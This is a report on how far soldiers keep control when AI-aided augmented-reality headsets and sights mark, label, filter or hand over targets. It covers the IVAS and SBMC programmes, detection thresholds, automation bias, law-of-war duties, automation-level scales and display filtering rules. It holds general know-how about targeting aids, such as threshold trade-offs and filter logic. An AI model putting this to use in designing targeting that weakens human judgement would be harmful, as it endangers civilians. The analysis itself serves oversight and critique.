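# Degrees of Human Control over AI-Assisted Military Perception and Targeting Displays

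## What the displays do and who is supposed to decide

Augmented-reality displays for soldiers are goggles, glasses or weapon sights that lay computer graphics over the soldier's view of the real scene. The graphics may show a map, a route or teammates' positions. They may also come from aided target recognition (AiTR), software that detects possible targets in sensor images and marks or labels them for a person. A mark is a box, glow or symbol that draws the eye to something without identifying it, whereas a label identifies it, for example as "enemy". According to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, the Army's research centre for sensors and communications hopes for less tired soldiers, better awareness of the surroundings and faster, more accurate decisions.

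A soldier wearing a headset of this kind still pulls the trigger, but the decision to fire rests partly on which parts of the scene the software has emphasized. How much of that decision is the soldier's own depends on what the display did beforehand and on what else the soldier could see, hear or ask.

The Army had such a display in mind from the start of its headset programme. In 2018 an officer described a soldier who scans to the left and sees a Russian-made T-90 tank. The system immediately alerts the squad member with the Javelin anti-tank missile, who destroys it. Breaking Defense (2018) added that the software would only warn and that a person would then decide whether to shoot. But the officer's example has no step for checking the tank between the alert and the kill, and the software also picks the shooter. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that a group working on the headset had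 written an algorithm that found people and vehicles, tracked them as they moved and highlighted them.

### One image, from sensor to trigger

A platoon at dusk might use a low-light or thermal sensor to see a figure beside a hedge 200 metres away. The low-light sensor amplifies the little visible and near-infrared light that the figure reflects. The thermal sensor records the figure's heat, which stands out well against cold ground, but it does not show the colour of a uniform. The Army's first headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), had both sensors. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's test office, also describes a short-range radio link that sent the picture from the rifle's sight to the goggles. Images could also come from outside the soldier's own equipment, since the Army's research centre is working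 on small drones that detect threats and relay them to the squad.

Fusion software then aligns the pictures and combines them into one. Because the sensors sit a few centimetres apart, they capture the figure from slightly different angles. If the software corrects poorly for this, the warm outline appears beside the body instead of on it.

The next step is detection, usually by a neural network that engineers have trained on large numbers of images in which people have drawn boxes around tanks, trucks or persons. For each new frame, the network returns candidate boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against real outcomes. The program drops boxes that score below a set threshold, merges boxes that overlap, and links the rest from frame to frame so that a mark follows a moving figure. All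 of this is harder at a distance, because a far-off person covers only a few pixels. *YOLOatr* (2025), a paper on target detection in thermal imagery, addresses small infrared objects against a cluttered background. A network trained to find persons detects only that a person is present. Deciding whether that person is an enemy requires a further inference, for example from a visible weapon or a missing friendly radio signal.

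The computer must now draw the box in the right place. On a see-through display, the real scene shifts as soon as the wearer's head turns, but the graphics follow after a delay. If the head turns at 100 degrees per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts the box 5 degrees off, which is about 17 metres at a distance of 200 metres, so the box may briefly mark somebody else. A video display can avoid this by drawing the box into the same frame as the scene, but the wearer then sees everything slightly late and sees only what the sensors recorded.

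Finally, the soldier shoots, takes cover, asks a teammate, looks longer or does nothing. An error or deliberate tampering at any earlier step could become part of the picture the soldier sees. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) warns that an adversary who gained control of the newer system could make it misidentify people and vehicles, possibly causing friendly or civilian deaths.

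### The equipment in late 2026

The US Army has taken delivery of almost 10,000 IVAS augmented-reality headsets and has put none of them into service. Microsoft developed IVAS from its commercial HoloLens headset under an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years. Early versions gave some wearers headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported on the end of the programme in July 2026. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, an Army evaluation had found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than existing equipment, and the Army had produced version 1.1 without an operational test. The finished units are obsolete and will stay in storage. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the estimated cost of the programme at $1.8 billion. The Army cancelled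 the operational assessment of the last version, 1.2, planned for April 2025, and is using 400 of those units to help design a successor. The complaints on record concern weight, comfort and poor low-light performance, and do not show how soldiers would have treated marked targets in combat.

The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), is at the prototype stage, and three suppliers hold contracts for it. The defence company Anduril, which also took over the IVAS contract from Microsoft in April 2025, has a $159 million SBMC contract, and the start-up Rivet has one for $195 million. Elbit America, a subsidiary of the Israeli firm Elbit, values its contract at $120.5 million. It joined last and was to deliver and test prototypes during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*.

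Anduril's first set consists of glasses made with Meta and Oakley, a bar of night sensors that swings down over them, a small computer, a battery and a controller. Soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried it in the field around the beginning of August 2026. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) puts the number of these sets in the "low hundreds", all still owned by Anduril and none formally delivered. Anduril is to supply 170 prototypes of a second design, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027. Rivet's chief executive told Military Times that the company has delivered its first 70 prototypes of Hard Spec, a pair of hardened smart glasses. The Army could choose a winner in fiscal year 2028.

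DefenseScoop's account of the Rangers' trial deals with hardware, weight and controls, and Quay Barnett, Anduril's general manager of warfighter systems, said that advanced software would follow in 2027, so the trial should not be read as a test of target recognition. At night, the second design replaces the view through the glasses with a digital image on a screen close to the eye, so that the software can lay all its daytime graphics over the dark scene as well. A soldier who doubts a mark by day can look past it at the real thing, but at night the mark and the picture behind it come from the same set of sensors.

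The advertising promises much more. Anduril presented EagleEye, a family of helmets, visors and glasses, in October 2025, and its SBMC entry is one variant, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Unveils EagleEye AI-Powered Headsets, Building Variant For Army’s SBMC Program*. The company's founder, Palmer Luckey, promised "an AI partner embedded in your display". Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) lists claims that EagleEye can show teammates' exact positions inside a building, warn of hidden threats, and track enemies behind walls or hills using other sensors on Lattice, Anduril's networking software. Anduril says Lattice can detect, track and classify every object of interest near the user. RBC-Ukraine's Ukrainian-language *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that computer vision is meant to recognise threats such as enemy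 trucks and artillery, and that control by voice, and later by gaze, is planned. It also reports that former soldiers and RAND analysts fear that radio traffic and on-screen graphics together will make soldiers lose track of their surroundings. Rivet also aims to let soldiers command robots and drones through AI agents.

Anduril's Australian subsidiary showed EagleEye in Canberra in November 2025 as a sales pitch for two Australian programmes, as Majumdar reports in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*. A rifle sight has got further than the headsets. The British Army began buying SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, in 2023, chiefly for use against small drones. SMASH detects and tracks a target in the sight picture and helps to time the shot.

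### Hits, misses and the threshold

When a sentry or a program looks for targets, there are four possible outcomes. Marking a real target is a hit, and leaving it unmarked is a miss. Marking something else is a false alarm, or false mark, and leaving it unmarked is a correct rejection. Psychologists and engineers use signal detection theory to describe the trade-off between these outcomes. The theory assumes that each object produces some amount of evidence, that targets produce more on average than other things do, and that the observer answers "target" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Because some other things produce more evidence than some targets do, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms.

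How well the observer can tell the groups apart is a separate quantity from where the threshold lies. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, it is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of targets marked, F is the share of other objects marked, and z converts a share into a distance in standard deviations from the middle of the curve. Suppose that a program scans 1,000 people, of whom 40 are fighters, with H = 90% and F = 5%. This gives a d′ of about 2.9, which is a good detector. It marks 36 fighters and misses 4. It also marks 48 of the 960 others, so that more than half of its marks are wrong, simply because fighters are rare in the crowd. If an engineer now raises the threshold until F falls to 1%, the same detector marks 29 fighters and about 10 others. Three marks in four are then correct, but 11 fighters go unmarked.

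Which setting is better depends on how common targets are and on what each error costs. If correct answers cost nothing, expected cost is lowest when the observer answers "target" only where

P(evidence | target) / P(evidence | other) > [P(other) / P(target)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

In the example, the first factor on the right is 960/40, or 24. Even someone who thought the two errors equally bad should therefore demand evidence that is 24 times more likely to come from a fighter than from anyone else. The bar should be far higher for a decision to shoot, where a false alarm can kill a civilian. A false mark does less harm by itself, so a designer may reasonably set the program's threshold low, accept many false marks in order to miss few fighters, and leave the stricter test to the soldier. This works only if the soldier applies that test using independent evidence,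 meaning what can be learned about the target without the software that marked it. The soldier, who will live with the errors, usually has no say in where the program's threshold lies.

### Automation bias and the human's place in the loop

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what it leaves out, when other evidence points the other way. A soldier may shoot at a marked figure despite signs that the figure is a farmer, or may stop searching a stretch of hedge where the display highlights nothing. Even a diligent soldier can make these errors. Someone who has seen a program be right many times has good grounds for trusting it, and under fire a second look means staying exposed for longer. But the same trust carries over to the cases where the program fails.

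Military writing often describes the human as "in the loop" if a weapon fires only after a person approves, or "on the loop" if it fires unless a person stops it. A soldier with smart glasses and an ordinary rifle is always in the loop, because the rifle fires only when the soldier pulls the trigger, so the term is little help in judging how much control a headset user has. It applies equally to someone who has watched a house for an hour and to someone who fires within a second at a red box on the display.

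Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, requiring people to have enough information, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and diplomats have argued over it since. Critics correctly object that "enough" has no agreed measure, but the standard does at least include things one can examine in a display. Power, for instance, includes being able to clear the graphics, and Barnett told DefenseScoop that a control on Anduril's headset does this, returning the wearer to a natural field of view. Information and time are harder to secure because the display affects what a soldier looks at and for how long.

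### What the law asks of the person who fires

The law of war places its duties on people and states. The main written source is the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under the basic duty of distinction, attackers must at all times distinguish fighters from civilians and may direct force only at fighters and other military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but holding a weapon does not by itself count as taking part. A shepherd or a shop guard may carry a rifle. Attackers also may not target a fighter who is surrendering or helpless from wounds. A detector trained to find armed people may draw the same box around all of these people, so the soldier has to tell them apart.

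Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and must break off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a rifleman under fire need not make the checks that a headquarters can make. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that the duty to break off an attack binds only those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. A display can affect that practical possibility by giving a soldier slightly more or less time to look.

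If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. States disagree on how much doubt is enough. Britain reads the rule as covering substantial doubt that remains after assessing the available information. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, decision-makers are to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. On either reading, the soldier has to know that there is doubt. Elbit America advertises SBMC for soldiers who "decide in milliseconds, and act with absolute certainty", but a detector only produces a score. If the display draws the same red box around a person scored at 0.6 and a person scored at 0.95, the soldier cannot tell which score is a reason to hold fire.

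## A scale from enhanced vision to automatic handover

Whether a soldier notices a reason to hold fire depends partly on how much of the looking and judging the software has already done. Engineers have graded how work is divided between people and computers since the 1970s, and the best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person could remotely control such a vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms, with a computer doing part of the work.

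The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only on request, and at level 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it moves the human from approving each action ("in the loop") to having only a chance to veto it ("on the loop").

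### What the existing scales grade

A single ten-level scale gives a machine one grade for a whole job, which works badly when the machine does a lot of one part and nothing of another. A thermal sight, for example, does all the heat sensing but plays no part in choosing whom to shoot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, calls the stage the machine supports the "type" of automation and the machine's share of control its "level".

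On this model, a rifle sight that tracks a target and times the shot has a high level of automation in the last stage and little in the third. A headset that finds people and names them has much automation in the first two stages and none in the last. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. A soldier who used to search a hedge and now checks boxes on a display has a different job and can make different mistakes.

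The scales written for weapons start later in the process. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed describing weapons by levels of human supervisory control instead of calling them autonomous or semi-autonomous, partly to make it clearer who is responsible for an attack. Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. His scale has five levels, which Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, set out for diplomats:

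1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal. He thinks level 2 could be acceptable if the human actually deliberates about the listed targets, and he rejects the other three levels. His rejection of level 3 is the most contentious, because a human is still in the loop. He rejects it because he thinks merely approving a program's choices encourages automation bias.

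Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted the scale with small changes in proposing rules that would assign a level to each use of a weapon. They describe L4 as supervision by a human who can override the program and abort the attack, and they state no time limit. Their L1 requires a human to select and engage targets and to initiate any attack, but it drops the word "deliberates". That omission matters for displays because a soldier who fires within a second at a figure in a red box has selected the target and started the attack, which meets L1 but not Sharkey's level 1, which also requires full awareness of the target area and sufficient time to think.

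Suppose three riflemen stand side by side. The first has no display, the second wears goggles that dim everything except people, and the third wears goggles that draw a red outline around one person and print "enemy" beside it. Each picks a target and pulls the trigger, so all three are at L1. But if the outlined person is a farmer, the third rifleman is much more likely than the other two to shoot him.

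The third rifleman is also hard to place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The goggles offer no list of actions, which points to level 1, but a red outline around one person in a crowd of thirty works much like the single suggestion of level 4. Both kinds of scale suit someone choosing among known targets or actions, whereas a headset mainly affects the earlier step of establishing what is there. Sharkey does list awareness of the target area among his conditions for meaningful control, but he requires this of the commander or operator, and the condition gives no way to compare two displays that affect awareness differently.

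### Six display levels

The six display levels used from here on were created for this report. They are based on the four-stage model, but they divide the early stages more finely because most of the headset's functions belong to those stages.

| Display level | Stage | What the software does | What remains for the soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance | Acquiring | Makes the whole scene easier to see, for example by amplifying light | Searching, identifying, deciding, shooting |
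| Filter | Acquiring | Shows some things and dims or removes others | The same tasks, in a scene that the software has edited |
| Mark | Acquiring and analysing | Draws a box, glow or symbol at a possible target | Identifying, deciding, shooting, and searching where there is no mark |
| Label | Analysing | Identifies the marked thing or scores its threat | Checking the label, deciding, shooting |
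| Recommend | Choosing | Ranks targets or proposes an action | Accepting the proposal or finding a better one |
| Hand over | Acting | Passes the target to a weapon | Approving the shot, or only stopping it |

Marks on a display could arguably count as either information gathering or analysis. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) follows earlier research in treating highlighting as a strong form of automated information gathering. This is right for a light that flashes beside an unread message, but a target detector has to classify part of the image before it can draw a box there, so its marks already contain some analysis.

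The levels are ordered by how far into the decision the software reaches, not by how much harm it does. A soldier who has watched a man for ten minutes and seen him fire a mortar may then use a sight that times the shot. The software reaches the last stage, but the soldier made the judgement about the man. A filter that reaches only the first stage can still remove a detail that would have changed the soldier's mind. At the lowest level, assistance often increases control, because a soldier who can see people in the dark has less need to fire at sounds.

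A product can also combine levels or skip some. A label normally needs a mark to attach to, but a sight can take over the timing of a shot without labelling anything. It is therefore more useful to identify which of the six functions a product performs than to give it one overall number.

### One figure at 300 metres

At dusk, a soldier sees a figure 300 metres away across a field, visible from the waist up behind a wall and carrying something long. The figure could be a fighter with a rifle, a farmer with a hoe, a shepherd with a rifle, or someone from the neighbouring platoon. In good light, a person with normal eyesight can resolve detail down to about one-sixtieth of a degree, or about 9 centimetres at this distance. The soldier could make out a long object, but not the trigger guard or the blade that would identify it.

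If the display only **enhances** the scene, it shows a warm upper body against a cold wall. If the thermal sensor spreads a 40-degree view over 1,280 pixels, each pixel covers about 16 centimetres at 300 metres. The visible part of the figure is five or six pixels high, and a metre-long object is about six pixels long and less than one pixel wide. The soldier now knows that somebody is there, which is valuable at dusk, but cannot tell a rifle from a hoe and knows that the whole decision is still open.

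A display that **filters** might dim the grass, the wall and any animals so that the soldier finds people sooner. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle who seems hostile until a quick look around shows that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. A soldier using this filter could take that quick look and still miss the goats, because the software has dimmed them as clutter.

If the software **marks** the figure, a box appears around it and draws the soldier's attention. The box has no text, but a soldier who knows that engineers trained the detector to find armed people will take it as a hint that the long object is a weapon. The soldier still has to identify the figure and search the rest of the field, where the software may have missed a second person lying in the grass.

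Now the box turns red and a **label** appears, "enemy, 0.82". The software has computed it from the same few pixels, and perhaps from the absence of a friendly radio signal. The soldier looks again at the long object and this time sees a rifle. Sharkey describes how fast, automatic thinking joins fragments into a story, so that people loading muckrakes onto a truck can seem to be loading rifles. The soldier had been asking what the figure was, but now asks whether the label is wrong and needs a reason to decide that it is.

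A display that **recommends** might rank this figure above two others and suggest that the soldier, who has a clear line of fire, shoot now. It does not offer waiting as an option, even though the man may be about to step out from behind the wall and waiting half a minute would settle the matter at little risk. The soldier can still wait, but has to think of it alone and reject an explicit suggestion to shoot.

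At the last level, the display **hands over** the target to a weapon. In one design, the soldier presses a button to send the figure's position to an armed drone, or to a sight that releases the shot once the aim is right. Another design starts a five-second countdown, during which the soldier can cancel. In both designs, the figure may walk out after the handover and turn out to be a man with a hoe on his shoulder, so the soldier needs a way to call off the attack until the last possible moment.

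### Four questions about the soldier's share

At the same display level, one soldier can have a real decision to make and another almost none, because the surroundings and the design of the trigger matter as much as the level. Four questions help to tell such cases apart.

**Is there independent evidence?** A second opinion is useful only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose the software mistakes 5 farmers in 100 for fighters, and a soldier looking without it mistakes 10 in 100. If the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same farmer in only 1 case in 200. If the soldier judges from the software's picture and adopts its errors, both can be wrong in 5 cases in 100, ten times as often. The soldier can get independent evidence from binoculars, a radio call to the neighbouring platoon or an hour of earlier observation. A teammate can't provide it if the network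 has sent the same label to the teammate's display.

Independent evidence must also include what the display leaves out. Sharkey says that people thinking fast build a coherent story from the evidence at hand without considering what might be missing. A soldier who does not know that the filter removes animals has no reason to check for goats that the display has hidden.

**Is there time to use the evidence?** Careful thinking needs attention and memory, and Sharkey points out that stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it. Quick thinking then takes over and tends to suppress doubt. A check is useful only if the soldier can finish it before the danger or the opportunity passes. If a radio call to the neighbouring platoon takes 20 seconds, the soldier can make it while the figure stands still behind the wall. If the figure raises the long object to the shoulder, the soldier may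 have two seconds. A display can give the soldier more time to look by marking the figure early, but it also tempts the unit to shoot earlier, which would use up the extra time.

**Does the soldier's answer differ when the machine is wrong?** A soldier may have good evidence and plenty of time and still follow the display. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only approved the computer's solutions became significantly less accurate when those solutions were wrong. The rate at which people agree with a machine does not show whether they catch its errors. Suppose a machine produces 100 labels, 90 right and 10 wrong. One soldier rejects 8 of the wrong labels and 2 of the right ones. Another rejects 10 right labels and accepts all 10 wrong ones. Both have agreed with the machine 90 times, but the first has made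 96 correct decisions and the second only 80. Researchers have devised a related measure, from 0 to 1, of how much of the variation in decisions the machine's output leaves unexplained. This measure also needs a record of errors beside it, because a soldier can depart from the machine's output without correcting any of its mistakes.

Soldiers may fail to answer a weapon's request because they are busy, wounded or have not seen it, so it matters whether the weapon fires without an answer. If a soldier misses one request in ten, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire on those targets for the moment, while one that fires unless the soldier objects attacks them without any human check. Sharkey argues that the second arrangement undermines the legal presumption in favour of civilians. There is a reasonable case for firing by default in a system that shoots down incoming rockets, because a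 late answer can kill the people it protects and the target is an object. That case does not extend to the figure behind the wall.

A soldier using a labelling display by day, with a teammate watching from the other side of the field, may have satisfactory answers to all four questions. At night, when one set of sensors supplies both the picture and the label, the same display fails the first question. The other three then matter less, because the soldier learns little by looking longer at the same six pixels.

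### Assistance that rises with workload

A display can change levels during use. Taylor attributes many of automation's unexpected losses of efficiency, performance and safety to designers fixing its type and level in advance. In adaptive automation, the machine instead takes on more work when the operator is overloaded and gives it back later. Rauffet describes several possible triggers: a critical event such as a breakdown, a drop in the operator's performance, or physiological signs of strain. For a soldier, the equivalents might be incoming fire, a run of unanswered messages and a change in heart rate.

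Rauffet reports an experiment of this kind with a simulated swarm of drones. Twenty-four participants searched for vehicles, managed the zones in which the drones flew and dealt with incoming messages. A program continuously estimated their mental workload from physiological and behavioural data. At high workload, the system made unprocessed messages and zones without drones flash on the screen. At overload, the highest grade, it could read an unprocessed message and mark the coordinates it contained with a red cross on the map. It could also decide to keep an empty zone and send drones to it. On the six-level scale, the assistance rose from marking items to acting on the machine's own choice, with no intermediate stage at which the machine recommended an action for the participant to accept.

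Compared with participants in an earlier experiment that used the same scenario without the aids, participants with the aids detected a significantly larger share of the vehicles, handled messages better and kept more closely to the prescribed procedures. They did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. They spent less time at high workload, but their time at overload did not change significantly, and their average workload did not fall. Rauffet explains that someone who finds more targets also has more to deal with. These results support the case for adaptive help, since an overloaded operator without it may never see the target. But the aids were tested together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of flashing messages from that of automatic decisions. The experiment also measured only how much the participants found and did, so it does not show whether they would have noticed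 a red cross in the wrong place.

That last point is critical for weapons, because people are least able to check a machine when they are overloaded, which is exactly when a system of this kind does the most on its own. Participants had to inspect a vehicle before locking on to it, and Rauffet considered this inspection among the actions suitable for automation. Automating it saves effort in a simulator, but in an attack the inspection may be how the soldier verifies that the target is lawful.

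Returning control to the operator creates its own problems. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm performance if it only changes the form of the operator's load, and treats switching into and out of automation as a separate design problem. A soldier who gets a target back from the machine after 30 seconds has to work out what happened in the meantime. Interest in intermediate levels of automation arose partly from this problem. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes them as a way to keep operators involved and aware of the situation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design requirements in *Automation* include meaningful tasks for users at every level of automation, on the ground that nobody can stay aware of a system's state by passively watching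 it.

Someone also has to decide when the level changes. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* distinguishes a computer that suggests a change from one that imposes it. The study began with the expectation that imposed changes would suit analysis and decision-making better, partly because answering a suggestion gives a busy operator one more task. That argument is sensible for someone managing a stream of routine tasks, but for a soldier it would mean that the display could start labelling people or proposing shots without being asked, at the height of a firefight. Heart rate is also a poor trigger for these changes, since it rises when a soldier runs uphill with a heavy pack. A safer design would let workload trigger only functions that the soldier had approved beforehand, and would never let it change a weapon that waits for approval into one that fires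 unless stopped.

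## Filtering: what the display leaves out

Filtering may look like the safest function for a soldier to approve in advance, because it adds nothing to the view. The reason to filter is to reduce clutter. A database can hold many facts about every building in a city, and people and vehicles keep moving among the buildings. Livingston, Rosenblum and colleagues report in *Military Applications of Augmented Reality*, a 2011 handbook chapter, that military commanders often compare handling this flow to sipping from a fire hose. Warden, Wickens and colleagues describe the trade-off for maps in *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort* (2024). Overlaying one set of data on another saves the eyes from moving between two displays, but it makes either set harder to concentrate on.

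Some filters leave out graphics, such as symbols and labels. A soldier wearing see-through glasses still sees a building but may not learn that it is a clinic. Other filters dim or erase real things in the picture, like the goats at dusk in the earlier example.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's filter

The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a filter for graphics as part of a wearable augmented-reality prototype for infantry. The crudest method would be to draw everything within a fixed distance, but that would drop a distant sniper and keep every nearby window. Working with Columbia University, the laboratory adopted a more flexible method, which Höllerer, Feiner and colleagues (2001) set out in *User Interface Management Techniques for Collaborative Mobile Augmented Reality*. Each user has a "focus", the region the user can perceive or act on, and each object has a "nimbus", the region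 over which it matters. An object's relevance is 0 if the two regions do not overlap and 1 if the user stands inside the nimbus. Otherwise it is

relevance = 1 − d,

where d is the distance from the user to the edge of the nimbus, divided by the length of one side of the user's box-shaped focus. If the box is 400 metres on a side and the nimbus begins 100 metres away, the relevance is 0.75. A sniper's nimbus grows with the range of the rifle, so a sniper counts from far off. In the laboratory's test images, a sniper reported behind a building stayed on the display while closer objects disappeared.

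The soldier's task affects the size of the nimbus. Experts score each object from 0 to 1 on several criteria, and each of the soldier's current tasks has a weight. The program then projects one list of numbers onto the other to calculate how well the scores match the weights. Suppose a clinic scores 0.1 for combat and 0.9 for treating the wounded. The result is 0.1 for a rifleman whose only task is combat, 0.9 for a medic who only treats the wounded, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62 for a soldier with weights of 0.8 for combat and 0.6 for treatment. Höllerer and colleagues took the scores for their prototype from US Army manuals and call the scoring difficult.

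By 2011 the laboratory had simplified the method and added a zone of operation. Livingston, Ai and colleagues, in *User interface design for military AR applications*, describe these steps:

1. Planners define an operation zone, such as a patrol route or an area to defend.
2. The soldier has two foci: the range of the weapon, and an adjustable range within which the soldier wants information.
3. The program calculates an impact zone for each object, in the simplest case a sphere as large as the object's maximum range of damage. A bomb beside a petrol station has a larger zone than the same bomb in a field.
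4. The program draws an object if its impact zone touches the operation zone and if, in addition, the object lies within either focus or its impact zone touches the adjustable one.
5. A separate rule always draws vital items, such as known enemy positions and improvised bombs, wherever they are.

### How a clinic drops out

Suppose a patrol is about to walk east along a straight street. The operation zone is 500 metres long and extends 50 metres either side of the street's centre line. A soldier at the western end has a rifle with a range of 300 metres and has set the information range to 400 metres.

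| Object | Position | Distance from soldier | Impact radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | 350 m along, 80 m to the side | 359 m | 100 m | Drawn, because its impact zone reaches into the operation zone |
| Clinic | 200 m along, 90 m to the side | 219 m | 20 m | Hidden, because its impact zone ends 20 m short of the operation zone |
| Known enemy position | 1,200 m along | 1,200 m | 500 m | Drawn by the special rule, although step 4 would hide it |

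The program leaves the clinic off the display, even though the clinic is closer than the petrol station and well within rifle range. It is designed to assess the threat each object poses to the patrol, and the clinic poses none. It does not assess the harm the patrol could do to the clinic, which the law requires the soldier to consider.

With written rules, anyone who notices the problem can trace it to a radius of 20 metres and change the number. That may not be possible with newer products. The Finnish company Distance Technologies has unveiled an augmented-reality system for military vehicles, with versions for soldiers on foot. Road to VR reports that the company promises "only the most critical information", selected with automated detection and AI-driven fusion of sensor data. British and Finnish forces have tried the system in the field, and the company plans wider deployment from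 2027. Road to VR's report doesn't include results from the trials or explain what counts as critical.

A neural network that learns from examples what matters may have no single number to correct. Its priorities come from those examples, and nobody can read them as one can read a list of rules. But a trained detector can respond to a truck that arrived a minute ago, while written rules apply only to objects in the database. This is an advantage because military information specialists warned the laboratory not to count on having an accurate model of the surroundings beforehand.

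### What decluttering gains

The best evidence for filtering comes from a US Navy study, *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), in which 27 experienced Navy users watched a crowded airspace in a simulated air-defence task. An algorithm continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% timelier than with an ordinary display, and the benefit was especially large for threats away from the centre. All but two users preferred the decluttered display.

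Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft the users judged to be significant threats. They distrusted the algorithm's ratings enough to spot-check them, which they could do because the dimmed symbols were still on the screen. The experiment compared dimming with no decluttering, so the 25% gain does not apply to a filter that removes objects.

A head-mounted display can lose a good deal of detail before people search more slowly. *Managing level of detail through peripheral degradation* reports an experiment in which participants searched for objects on a display with a detailed inset and a degraded grey picture around it. When the inset covered a quarter of the display, they were not significantly slower than with full detail everywhere. They were slower when it covered 2.25%, and slowest with no inset. These were search tasks, but a soldier also has to notice things nobody told him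 to look for.

Clutter does not always do harm. *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) tested displays for supervising groups of robots and asked operators questions about the situation. On one display, clutter 15 seconds before a question had a weak positive correlation (0.16) with the accuracy of answers about basic facts, so operators did slightly better when the screen was fuller. This may be because the measure of clutter included the area covered by highlighted targets, and so counted useful symbols as clutter.

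### What it may cost in noticing the unexpected

People often fail to see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), a study of drivers' displays, describes the classic experiments. In one, viewers watched two events superimposed on the same screen and pressed a button whenever a slap or a ball pass occurred in the event they were following. In another, viewers identifying passes in a ball game frequently missed a woman with an umbrella. The easier a task was or seemed, the more likely people were to notice other things.

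A filter could therefore help by making the main task easier and freeing attention for surprises. But designers set a filter by what they expect to matter, so surprises are also what it is most likely to remove, and users can't notice an object that is missing from the picture. Researchers have measured the gain in speed, at least for Navy consoles, but there appears to be no published experiment that measures how often soldiers miss unexpected things through a filtered headset. Höllerer and colleagues had not yet run formal user studies of their filter, though prospective military users liked it. Livingston and colleagues report that the later version worked well in tests, but their experiment with 14 laboratory staff concerned a different function, judging the distance of objects hidden behind buildings.

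### Displays that follow the operator's eyes

A display can also hold back an alert unless the operator misses a change. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this in *Eyes on the Mission* with 25 participants, most of them students with military training, who used three drones to protect a simulated convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If a participant had not noticed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the software displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. If the participant was already looking at the relevant area, it showed no alert.

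Each participant completed one run with the cues and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Scores were significantly higher with the cues, but only among participants who did the run without cues first. Jei and colleagues suggest that people used the cues better once they knew the task. A simpler explanation is that practice and the cues helped by similar amounts. Participants who had the cues second would have gained from both, while for those who had the cues first, practice would have made up for losing them in the second run. The cues did not significantly shorten the time to the first decision after an interruption.

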